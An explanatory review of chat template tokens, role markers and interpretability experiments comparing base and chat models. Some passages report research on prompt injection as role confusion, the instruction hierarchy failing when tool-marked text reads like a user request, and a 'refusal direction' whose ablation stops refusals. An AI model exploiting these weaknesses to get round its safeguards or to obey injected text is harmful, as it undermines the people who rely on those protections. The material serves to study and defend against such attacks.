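# Chat template tokens and the transfer of mechanisms from base to chat models

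## What is a chat template, and how does a base model become a chat model?

A chat template is a fixed pattern of tokens that wraps each message in a conversation with a language model and marks who is speaking. Chatbot users never see these tokens. Software inserts them before the text reaches the model, so the model receives the markers and messages as one string. Developers make a chat model by taking a base model, which has learned only to continue general text, and training it on conversations in this format.

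Some researchers studying this step look at the marker tokens, and find that information about the prompt collects there and that refusals of harmful requests depend on that information. Others compare the internals of base and chat models, and find that much of what they had identified in the base model still works in the chat model.

### From continuing text to holding a conversation

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, puts a manageable vocabulary at 32,000 to 128,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. To write text, software uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it and runs the model again. In an example from Mistral AI's documentation,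 the text so far is "Hello, how are you". The model predicts a question mark, then runs again on the text with the question mark added.

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights until the true next token gets a high probability across an enormous body of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper on Meta's Llama 3 family, describes this as the first of two stages of development. In symbols, training lowers the loss

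$$L = -\sum_i \log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. Nothing in this formula singles out questions as things to answer. After "What is the capital of France?" a base model may continue with the answer, or with four more quiz questions, because the web contains both kinds of page. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* notes accordingly that the Llama 3 base models have no prompt format at all.

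Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but trains on example conversations formatted with the chat template. Developers usually compute the loss only on tokens that the assistant should produce. Roitman advises leaving role markers out of the loss, and *HobbyLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models, gives a tool-use example in which only the final answer and the end-of-text token contribute to the loss, while the earlier turns serve as context. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically follows and shifts the model toward replies that people rate highly. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses, a chat model still just continues a sequence of tokens.

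Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and doesn't change the architecture, so the base and chat models have the same layers and the same width of internal vector. When both models process the same tokens, the vector at layer 12, position 20 in one corresponds to the vector at the same layer and position in the other. Researchers can subtract the two vectors or measure the angle between them. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measures the angle on ordinary pretraining text.

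Base and chat models are harder to compare at the template markers themselves. According to PyTorch's tutorial *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data*, the extra special tokens in the Llama 3 base model's vocabulary are untrained. A difference between the base and chat models at a marker therefore reflects both changes to the network and the base model's lack of training on that token. Galichin and colleagues avoid this problem when comparing how the two models process instructions by giving the base model a line break in place of the chat template.

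### One prompt, token by token

Llama 3 is a convenient example because Meta documents its template in full. Consider a prompt with the system message "You are a helpful assistant" and the question "What is the capital of France?", both from Meta's *Llama 3.1* page. Without the two date lines that Meta also puts in the system message, the prompt is 27 tokens long, so the reply begins at the 28th.

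| Position | Token | Part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | begin-of-text marker | start of the prompt |
| 2–5 | start-of-header marker, "system", end-of-header marker, double line break | system header |
| 6–10 | "You", "are", "a", "helpful", "assistant" | system message |
| 11 | end-of-turn marker | close of the system message |
| 12–15 | start-of-header marker, "user", end-of-header marker, double line break | user header |
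| 16–21 | "What", "is", "the", "capital", "of", "France" | user message |
| 22 | "?" | user message: last instruction token |
| 23 | end-of-turn marker | template region |
| 24–27 | start-of-header marker, "assistant", end-of-header marker, double line break | template region: assistant header |
| 28 | "Paris", for instance | first token of the reply |

The system message sets the context and rules for the whole conversation. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's text. The template region is everything between that token and the reply, here positions 23 to 27. Many papers call the tokens in this region the post-instruction tokens. The last four tokens of the region form the assistant header.

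Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that a prompt always ends with this header. Without it, according to Hugging Face, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A developer can also place the opening words of an answer after the header, from position 28 onward, and the model continues from there. This is called a prefill, and people use it for harmless purposes such as forcing an answer into a set data format.

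Two details of the table matter for later experiments. First, only three of the five tokens in the template region are special markers. The other two, the word "assistant" and the line break, are ordinary vocabulary entries that appeared constantly in the base model's pretraining data. Second, the model computes its prediction for position 28 at position 27, so it predicts the first word of every reply at a template token, whatever the user asked.

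### What each position can contain

Each token has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. It starts as the token's entry in a learned table, and every layer adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ in two steps:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

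The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another.

It does so through attention heads, several of which run side by side in each layer. A head uses learned matrices to turn each residual stream into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. At position $i$ it gives every permitted position $j$ a weight, and then takes a weighted sum of the values:

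$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in the key vector, and the softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. If a head at position 27 puts weight 0.7 on "France" at position 21 and 0.3 on "assistant" at position 25, it computes $0.7v_{21} + 0.3v_{25}$. Another learned matrix multiplies that sum, and the result is added to the residual stream at position 27.

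The term $M_{ij}$ is the causal mask. It equals zero when $j \le i$ and minus infinity when $j > i$, which makes the attention weight on every later token zero. Each position can therefore attend only to itself and earlier positions.

In the numbered prompt, positions 1 to 15 come before the question, and the architecture gives them no access to later tokens. Their vectors are therefore identical whether the user goes on to ask about France or about building a bomb, so no experiment could find a trace of the request in the user header. The same limit applies within the message, so at "capital" the network has no access to the name of the country. Position 22 is the first with access to the whole question.

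Positions 23 to 27 hold the same tokens in every conversation, but the attention heads there can attend to the whole question. If the vector at position 25 differs between a question about France and an equally long one about Italy, the difference must have come through attention, since the token there is "assistant" both times. For this reason, *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) restricts its analysis to this closing part of the template. It also matches each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same token length, so that the positions line up.

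Causal attention determines only what information a position could hold. It takes experiments to find out whether the network stores anything useful at position 25. Causal attention is also less restrictive in a longer conversation, because the header of the user's second message comes after the first exchange and may hold information about it.

### Templates differ, and so do the roles

Chat templates follow no common standard. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five well-known chat models, and all five differ. Formats can differ even between models with the same base. Hugging Face shows two chat models built from Mistral-7B, one of which puts tags around the user's message while the other names each speaker. Mistral AI's *Tokenization* page records template versions that differ by single spaces. Meta changed its header markers again for Llama 4, according to the Llama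 4 page in its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong control tokens makes a model drastically worse.

The template region also differs between families. Qwen and Gemma models have a five-token region much like Llama 3's, except that Gemma names the replying role "model". Llama 2 has only a closing tag, `[/INST]`, and never names the assistant. Its tags are not special tokens either. In PyTorch's tutorial, the Llama 2 tokenizer splits the opening tag into three ordinary tokens: `[`, `INST` and `]`. *HobbyLM* also uses plain words for its roles. A finding about "the assistant token" in Llama 3 may therefore have no direct equivalent in Llama 2, and a result from one family could be an accident of its format. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tests several families for this reason, arguing that an effect that appears across such varied markers cannot come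 from any single template.

Newer uses of chat models have also added roles and fields. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, needs a way to mark tool output. Llama 3.1 introduced a role for this called "ipython", along with a separate end-of-message marker for when the model has called a tool and is waiting for the result. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their templates often put it in a separate field, as Hugging Face describes for Qwen and Gemma. A prefill in the answer field closes the reasoning block before the model has generated anything, while a prefill in the reasoning field leaves it open.

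In a reasoning model, a long stretch of the model's own text can come between the assistant header and the answer. Leong and colleagues studied models of the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B generation, in which the reply immediately follows the header, so this older evidence may not apply to reasoning models.

### Reading and changing the residual stream

Most of the experiments below treat concepts as directions in the residual stream. A linear probe is the simplest test for such a direction. It takes a vector $x$ from some layer and position, computes a score $w \cdot x$ with a fixed vector $w$, and checks whether the score passes a threshold. If one threshold sorts new prompts correctly, the vectors contain information about the concept in an easily readable form, but the probe does not show whether the network uses it.

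One way to get $w$ is the difference of means. Run the model on two groups of prompts, average the vectors in each group at a given layer and position, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_A - \mu_B$$

Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions (4,096 is typical, according to Roitman), but this example uses two. Suppose French prompts average $(3, 1)$ and English prompts average $(1, 1)$. The difference is $r = (2, 0)$, and the unit vector in that direction is $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$. Leong and colleagues set their probes' threshold midway between the two groups' average scores, which here is 2. A new prompt with the vector $(5, 2)$ scores 5, so it counts as French.

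Every layer and position yields its own $r$. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) collect candidates at the last five positions of the prompt, which are positions 23 to 27 in Llama 3. A model with 32 layers therefore has 160 candidates. These positions suit the method because each holds the same token in every prompt, so the average depends less on the wording of the request. Arditi and colleagues searched the same region to find their refusal direction, whose removal stops refusals.

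Steering adds the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, the average English vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(3, 1)$, the average French one. If the model then answers in French, the direction is enough to cause the behaviour.

Ablation removes the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The vector $(5, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$. If the model can no longer answer in French, French answers needed that direction. Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer but ablate at every layer and position, because a later layer could otherwise add the direction back.

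The flaw in ablation is that it can leave a vector that resembles neither group. In the toy example, English prompts have a value of 1 along this direction, but ablation sets it to 0. Siu and colleagues also test an affine version, which sets the component to the comparison group's average and would give $(1, 2)$.

### Finding out which position matters

Activation patching needs no direction. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies one internal state from the second run into the first, and watches how the output changes. Leong and colleagues define the indirect effect of a state $s$ on a measure $m$ as

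$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(s = s_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the state by force and lets the rest of the computation run on from there.

Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of France and the patch prompt asks for the capital of Italy. Let $m$ be the probability of "Rome" at position 28, with a value of 0.01 in the first run and 0.95 in the second (the numbers are invented). Copying the state from the Italy run into position 21 at an early layer might raise $m$ to 0.90, an indirect effect of 0.89. Copying position 15 has an effect of exactly zero at every layer, because the two runs are identical up to and including that position. After the last layer, only position 27 affects the prediction, so patching it raises $m$ by the full 0.94 and patching any other position has no effect.

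The relevant information about the country moves from the user's word to a template token somewhere in the intermediate layers, and patching layer by layer shows where. Leong and colleagues divide the effect of patching by the gap between the two runs so that they can compare models.

### Splitting a state into features

Probes and differences of means find only what the experimenter thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the other side. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states out of a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. Galichin and colleagues use this version:

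$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a score for each feature from the state $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the sparse code $z$. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one direction per feature, and it sums the directions of the active features, each weighted by its score, to form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training lowers the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

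With four features, scores of 0.2, 5.1, 0.3 and 2.4 and $k = 2$, the code is $(0, 5.1, 0, 2.4)$, and the reconstruction is 5.1 times the second direction plus 2.4 times the fourth, plus the offset. Galichin and colleagues train autoencoders with 65,536 features and let 100 be active at once. This tight limit is meant to make each feature stand for one recognisable thing, such as Python code, but the loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

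An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations can also take the chat model's activations as input, since the vectors have the same length. How well it reconstructs them is a direct test of how much fine-tuning has changed the network. A crosscoder, a related method, learns a single set of features from both models together.

Researchers have used these tools to study two questions. The first is what the template tokens do. Roitman describes role markers as structural delimiters, which developers do not train to carry meaning. That is a fair account of the intention, but positions 23 to 27 can attend to the whole request, and the model predicts the first word of the answer from position 27. The second question is how much of the chat model was already in the base model before it was trained on templated conversations.

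## Do role markers tell the model who is speaking?

Role markers began as labels that people typed into prompts. Around 2020, people using the base model GPT-3 wrote "User:" before a question and "Assistant:" after it, because the model had been trained on enough written dialogue to continue with an answer. ChatGPT replaced the typed labels with template markers that users cannot write themselves (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*). Developers later added the tool and reasoning roles.

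Roles also carry different levels of authority. In the instruction hierarchy, system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool output, which the model should use as information without obeying it. The model's own reasoning has a special status because the model would gain nothing from reasoning if it then re-argued every conclusion.

A chat model has to track which role each piece of text belongs to, but in ordinary conversations it could do so without the markers. Text under the user marker sounds like a user, and the system message nearly always comes first, so wording and position alone would identify the right source almost every time. To find out what the markers contribute, researchers have to test conversations where the markers conflict with the wording or position.

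### Role probes

A linear probe trained on ordinary conversations would have the same problem, because it could score well by recognising questions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) avoid this by holding the text constant. They take 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from web-crawl collections and make five copies of each, under system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool markers. They run all 1,250 sequences through the model and collect the residual stream at every token of the passages, leaving out the markers themselves. At each layer they then fit a probe that turns a vector $h$ into a probability for each role $r$:

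$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})}$$

The five copies contain the same words, so the probe can use only the differences that the role marker causes. Position could still reveal the role, because a reasoning model's answer comes after its reasoning block. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler in that block and matching filler before the other roles.

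The probes classify new neutral passages with high accuracy. The same word from a web page therefore produces a different vector depending on the role marker before it, and the marker continues to affect vectors well into the text that follows.

Ye and colleagues tested real dialogue using a two-turn chat with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. They ran the chat through the model three times, with correct markers, with no markers, and with everything under user markers. The table shows the average score that each kind of text received for its original role at a middle layer.

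| Markers in the chat | Reasoning text | User text | Assistant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| All under user markers | 85% | 82% | 92% |

Removing the markers hardly changed the scores. The reasoning text still scored 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user when it was inside user markers. Phrases such as "The user wants" evidently shift the residual stream in the same direction as a reasoning marker does, but more strongly.

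This is one conversation in one model, gpt-oss-20b. In their longer write-up, Ye and colleagues note that this model separates the user, assistant and reasoning roles unusually well, and that the reasoning role is linearly separable in fewer models than the other two.

The researchers tested the user role more broadly. They sampled 200 conversations from two public datasets, had each model write its own replies, and placed each whole conversation under tool markers. An agent faces the same conflict when a web page contains text that sounds like a request.

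| Model | User score under user markers | User score under tool markers | Tool score under tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The markers have some effect, but they do not decide which role the model assigns to the text. If they did, the middle column would be close to zero. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, user-style text under user markers had a tool score of 4.1%, so the average scores favoured "user" over "tool" by about 20 to 1. Under tool markers, the ratio fell to about 4 to 1, still in favour of "user".

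For system text, position was a stronger clue than the markers. Ye and colleagues stripped the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly marked, at token 100. Unmarked text at the very start scored close to 100% for system, and the score fell steadily further into the prompt. The genuine system message scored about 5%. But gpt-oss-20b normally receives its system message first, so one in the middle of a prompt is an unfamiliar input. The researchers also didn't try this on any other model.

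They also found that attacks placing text in a low-authority role succeed more often when the probes give that text a high score for the role it imitates.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the network has a single feature for each role, which both markers and style activate. Their data support only the weaker claim that the two effects overlap along the direction the probe found. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so it could contain another direction that tracks the marker but not style. Training a probe on neutral text doesn't favor that direction, because style never varies with role there and a probe that also responds to style would be just as accurate. Training on passages in which style and marker indicate different roles would be a better way to look for it.

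### The same claim in a different role

*The Self-Correction Illusion* examines why models often miss errors in their own reasoning that they would catch in someone else's. It found that moving a sentence from one role to another caused large changes, which is evidence against the view that style outweighs markers.

The researchers insert a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written thoughts while it works on a problem. They keep only the tasks in which the model continues for two more turns without flagging the step. Then they ask it to audit its reasoning. In one condition, the false step appears only in its original place. In the others, an exact copy also appears in a user message (with or without the word "Wait"), a calculator's tool response, or a system message inside a tag named "memory". A second model judges whether the reply explicitly identifies the step as wrong.

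The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and problem type, drawn from nine models and three kinds of problem, with 30 tasks per combination. In 10 combinations, at least one external role significantly raised the share of flagged errors, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of these remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two combinations without a significant gain already had baselines of 67% and 77%. In Llama-3.3-70B, a plain user message raised flagging from 0% to 60% in arithmetic and from 0% to 93% in logic puzzles.

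Simply repeating the claim might draw attention to it, so the study includes several controls for Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic:

| Where the copy of the false step appears | Errors flagged |
|---|---|
| No copy | 16.7% |
| Model's own thoughts, a second time | 23.3% |
| System message, nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| Bare brackets, no role | 33.3% |
| Meaningless XML tag, no role | 40.0% |
| Plain user message | 43.3% |
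| Calculator response | 43.3% |
| System message, "memory" tag | 70.0% |

Neither repetition nor the system role explains much. The study credits the system role with the rise from 40% to 70%, but that step also changes the tag from a meaningless letter to the word "memory". With a nonsense tag, the system role did no better than a wrapper with no role. Much of this rise, the largest effect, therefore comes from a word that anyone could type. The plain user message is better evidence that the role marker has an effect, because it adds no such word. It beat the repeated thought by 20 points, or six of 30 tasks.

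Relabelling did not improve the answers either. Qwen2.5-72B reached the correct final answer in 77% of the baseline trials and 80% of those with the memory message. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 70% to 57%, a drop too small to be significant in this sample. The models usually worked out the right value even without the new role, which affected whether they mentioned the mistake.

A companion test used problems that the models had solved correctly. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from its own thoughts 83% of the time. When the claim came in a user, tool or memory message, the models tested adopted it at most 3.3% of the time. Adding one sentence that told Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory as true without checking raised its adoption rate for memory messages to 70%.

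These results are compatible with those from the role probes. A line like "5 × 16 = 96" has hardly any style to compete with the marker, so it is closer to the neutral passages, where the probes could read the marker, than to a chatty request under a tool marker. The role probes also read vectors at the tokens of a text, whereas *The Self-Correction Illusion* mainly counts what the model writes afterwards. *The Self-Correction Illusion* also tried a probe, on an averaged final-layer vector, but that probe predicted which errors the model would flag no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Running role probes on the relabelled claims would connect the two results.

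### What training on roles can teach instead

Fine-tuning could make a model respect role markers more, but only if the training data make the markers necessary. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to follow the instruction hierarchy. The system message told the model to decline certain requests, and the researchers added a sentence cancelling that rule to either the user message or the system message. The model should ignore the added sentence in the user message but follow it in the system message. The fine-tuned model declined 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%, so the training had removed most of the model's sensitivity to the role.

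The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples, each with a task in the system message and an ambiguous user message. For example, if the task was to classify questions and the user message was "What if humans could live forever?", the model was supposed to reply "Hypothetical" and not start a discussion. Fine-tuning raised scores on adversarial tests, but when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, the output stayed largely the same. The model had learned to obey certain kinds of task regardless of which message they were in. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the success rate on one test from 33% to 96%.

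That repair exposed a second shortcut. When general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the main instruction, performance on a simplified test fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the instruction reduced performance much less. Inserting empty tokens, or just changing the position numbers the network receives, weakened the main instruction in the same way, so the cause was distance from the start of the text. The model treated whatever came first as the privileged instruction and didn't distinguish between the parts that followed, even though the markers still showed where the system message ended.

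Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining leaves a network good at recognising the first tokens of a text but poor at using markers it has rarely seen. Fine-tuning the marker tokens' embeddings raised the score on that test only from 33% to 35%. Leaving a gap of 512 in the position numbers between the system and user messages raised it to 62%. The gap indicates the role of every token in the user message, while a marker indicates it only once, at the start.

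Whether position favours the beginning depends on the model, though. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of conflicting instructions and varied how each instruction was presented. When both were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the cases in which they followed either. When they were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. An operator's policy at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions in every Qwen model they tested, but won 63% and 76% of them in the two gpt-oss models.

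To isolate the effect of the role, the study sent the same policy either as a system message or as a user message with a text label saying it came from the operator. When the policy came first, the Qwen models obeyed it 5 to 38 points less often as a system message than as a labelled user message. The two gpt-oss models have a separate developer role for such policies, which the study used instead of the system role. These models obeyed the policy 11 to 26 points more often as a developer message than as a labelled user message on formatting, ordering and refusal tasks, but 11 to 14 points less often on tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file. The tool tasks are hard to interpret because the templates also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so changing the policy's role changes its position relative to them.

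In gpt-oss-20b, style affects the probe scores more than role markers do, but a marker still changes which instruction the model follows. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank system, developer and user messages in that order. This may be why the marker has more effect in these models than in other families, although Laddha and colleagues point out that the families also differ in other ways.

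Results from the gpt-oss models also complicate the finding on position. The models followed a developer message at the end of the prompt in 88% of conflicts, compared with 54% to 63% for the same text with only a label. Yet the system message that Ye and colleagues placed late had a probe score of only 5% for system. The markers differ, so these results don't contradict each other outright, but they make it risky to treat a probe's system score as a measure of authority.

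### Conflicts inside the network

Two studies have examined model internals when system and user messages conflict. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct conflicting instructions, such as "at least 10 sentences" from the system and "less than 5" from the user. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which instruction the reply would follow with an AUC above 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of that signal was present by about layer 10.

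Zeng then calculated how much each instruction's tokens contributed, through attention, to the first word of the reply. In 25.61% of prompts, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions. (The conference abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17%.) The system instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.52% of prompts. When the user message contained both instructions, one backed by a professional majority and the other by a minority, the majority-backed instruction contributed at least as much as the other in 71% of prompts. Zeng takes this to mean that the model detects conflicts between system and user but has no stable rule for settling them.

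This doesn't rule out role confusion, because any two contradictory instructions can push in opposite directions, whoever gave them. A probe that predicts which instruction will win detects a decision, which the network might have based on the order or wording of the instructions.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B would follow. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both outcomes, was 97%. To measure how much wording could explain, they also tested a classifier given only which instructions were in conflict, how they were phrased and which was in the system message. It reached 80%, so the 17-point gap is a better measure of what the probe found than the 97% alone.

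They also compared eight models' behaviour with a control that put both instructions in one user message. Using the system role raised how often the model followed the first instruction by 45 points in Gemma-4-31B and 20 in gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's drop may come from the boundary between the messages, which the control removes, rather than from the system role itself. In the models of Laddha and colleagues, the boundary alone lowered compliance with the first instruction by 20 to 61 points.

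Balp-Straffon and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts, and the results show that a probe's accuracy can reveal little about cause. Without steering, the model followed the system in 13.2% of coherent replies. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 15.6%, while steering with an average of four probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%. Three standard methods for finding the direction gave vectors at wide angles to one another, though all three separated the outcomes well.

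The same caution applies to the role probes, because Ye and colleagues change the text and measure the score, so something else about the text could be driving both the score and the behaviour. Steering along the user direction without changing the text would test whether the network relies on that direction. Ye and colleagues also probe only four open-weight models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Zeng analyses only one, of 8 billion. The role probes skip the positions of the markers by design, while Zeng, as well as Balp-Straffon and colleagues, measure their signals at the end of the prompt, where the template opens the assistant's turn.

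## Why does information collect at template tokens?

The end of the prompt is a convenient place for a network to store what it has computed about a request. In the numbered Llama 3 prompt, the architecture requires only that the information determining the reply's first word reach position 27 by the final layer. Positions 23 to 26 need not hold anything useful, and later words in the reply can attend directly to "France" at position 21.

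Training might still favour a summary in the template region. The vector at "capital" has to represent that word and help predict the next one, while a delimiter after the question can draw on the whole question and has little meaning of its own to represent. If the attention heads there compute once that the user wants the name of a city, every later token can copy the result instead of working it out again from the question. Fine-tuning can rely on the template region because it sits between every user message and its reply in a chat model's training data, whereas a comma in ordinary text may not fall in a useful spot. This is an argument from the architecture, and experiments have tested only some of its consequences.

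Those experiments support claims of different strength. A probe shows only that information is readable at a token. To show that the model uses the information there, researchers have to intervene on that token alone, for example with activation patching. To show that the model uses it only there, they also have to remove the information everywhere else, keep the state at that token, and find that the behaviour persists.

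### Commas and full stops in base models

Language models store summaries at delimiters even before chat tuning. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tried to reconstruct the preceding text from the internal states at individual tokens of Wikipedia articles. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, this worked best at determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and worst at nouns. The study didn't alter the internal states, so it shows only that earlier text can be recovered from tokens such as commas, not that the models use it.

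In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues did intervene. They found a direction in the residual stream of the base models GPT-2 and Pythia that separates positive from negative sentiment. They then gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and the model should prefer "excited" if John loves parties and "nervous" if he hates them.

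The researchers replaced the value vectors (what later positions copy through attention) with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They held the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend elsewhere. Replacing the values for whole phrases such as "John hates parties," cut the score gap between the right and wrong word by 75%. Replacing only the values at the commas cut it by 37%, about as much as replacing only the values at the words before them (38%).

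Delimiters mattered more as the distance grew. The researchers varied the amount of irrelevant text after each preference, then divided the effect of replacing the full stops by the effect of replacing the phrases before them. The ratio was 0.29 with no irrelevant text, 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. This was one artificial task over a very short range, so applying the trend to prompts of thousands of tokens is a guess.

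Tigges and colleagues also tested Pythia-2.8b on real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, which accounts for 18 of the 38 lost points. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. Replacing each comma's whole state with an average comma state lowered accuracy to 81%, barely below the result of removing only the sentiment direction there, so sentiment was nearly all the information at the commas that the model used for this task. The model uses the summaries at the commas, but it also uses sentiment information at other tokens.

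### Labels and field names in prompts with examples

A base model can often do a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. For instance, each example might give a film review after "Review:" and its label after "Sentiment:". These repeated field names act as an improvised template. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied where GPT2-XL and GPT-J store information from such examples. They suggested that information from each example collects at its label word, such as "Positive", in early layers and moves to the final position in later layers.

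Researchers tested the gathering step by stopping the label words from attending to any earlier text. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the models' answers substantially. Blocking it in the last five layers, or for randomly chosen other words, had little effect.

They also ran the model on the examples, discarded its internal states everywhere except at the label words and field names, and had it classify new text with only the remaining states to attend to. The table gives the results for GPT-J, averaged over four classification tasks.

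| What the model could attend to | Accuracy | Same answer as with full examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full examples | 56.8% | 100% |
| States at label words and field names | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| States at field names and random other words, best of 20 sets | 52.3% | 71.1% |
| Labels and field names as bare text | 40.8% | 53.5% |

The bare text contains the same words, so the 15-point gap between it and the stored states must come from information from the examples that those states contain. The evidence that label words are special is weaker, because the best random set came within about three points in accuracy, though it agreed with the full prompt much less often. GPT2-XL also lost more from the compression, falling from 51.9% to 45.0%. The states at the label words were not enough by themselves, since without those at the field names, the models tended to output common words such as "the" instead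 of a label.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at the field names. They divided the examples into template words ("Article:", "Answer:"), stopwords including punctuation, and content words. After the model processed the full prompt, they let the test item attend to only one of these groups, plus the label words and the opening instruction. The table shows average accuracy over six classification tasks.

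| Part of the examples visible to the test item | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 36.0% | 53.3% | 59.5% |
| Content words | 37.9% | 39.2% | 49.5% |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 59.4% | 62.9% | 77.9% |
| Template words | 67.3% | 71.4% | 79.2% |

Llama 2 7B averaged 70.7% with everything visible and about 67% with only the content words hidden. The content words still contribute, but mostly indirectly. In further experiments that cut the flow of information between groups of words, Bai and colleagues found that the template words and stopwords absorb information from the content words. By the time the model classifies the new item, it hardly needs the original text of the examples.

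This nearly shows that the model uses the information only at the delimiters, but there are several kinds of delimiter. Stopwords and punctuation recovered much of the accuracy without the template words, so the same information must be available in more than one place. The label words also stayed visible and could have supplied some of that information.

### Does the model depend on delimiters alone?

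Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) test this directly with a blunter experiment in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" One layer at a time, they set the states at the full stops and question mark to zero. If accuracy collapses, the punctuation is necessary at that layer. They also ran the reverse test, keeping those states and setting all the others to zero, which shows that the punctuation is sufficient at that layer if accuracy survives.

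Punctuation was necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. A language model therefore does not have to form a summary at punctuation.

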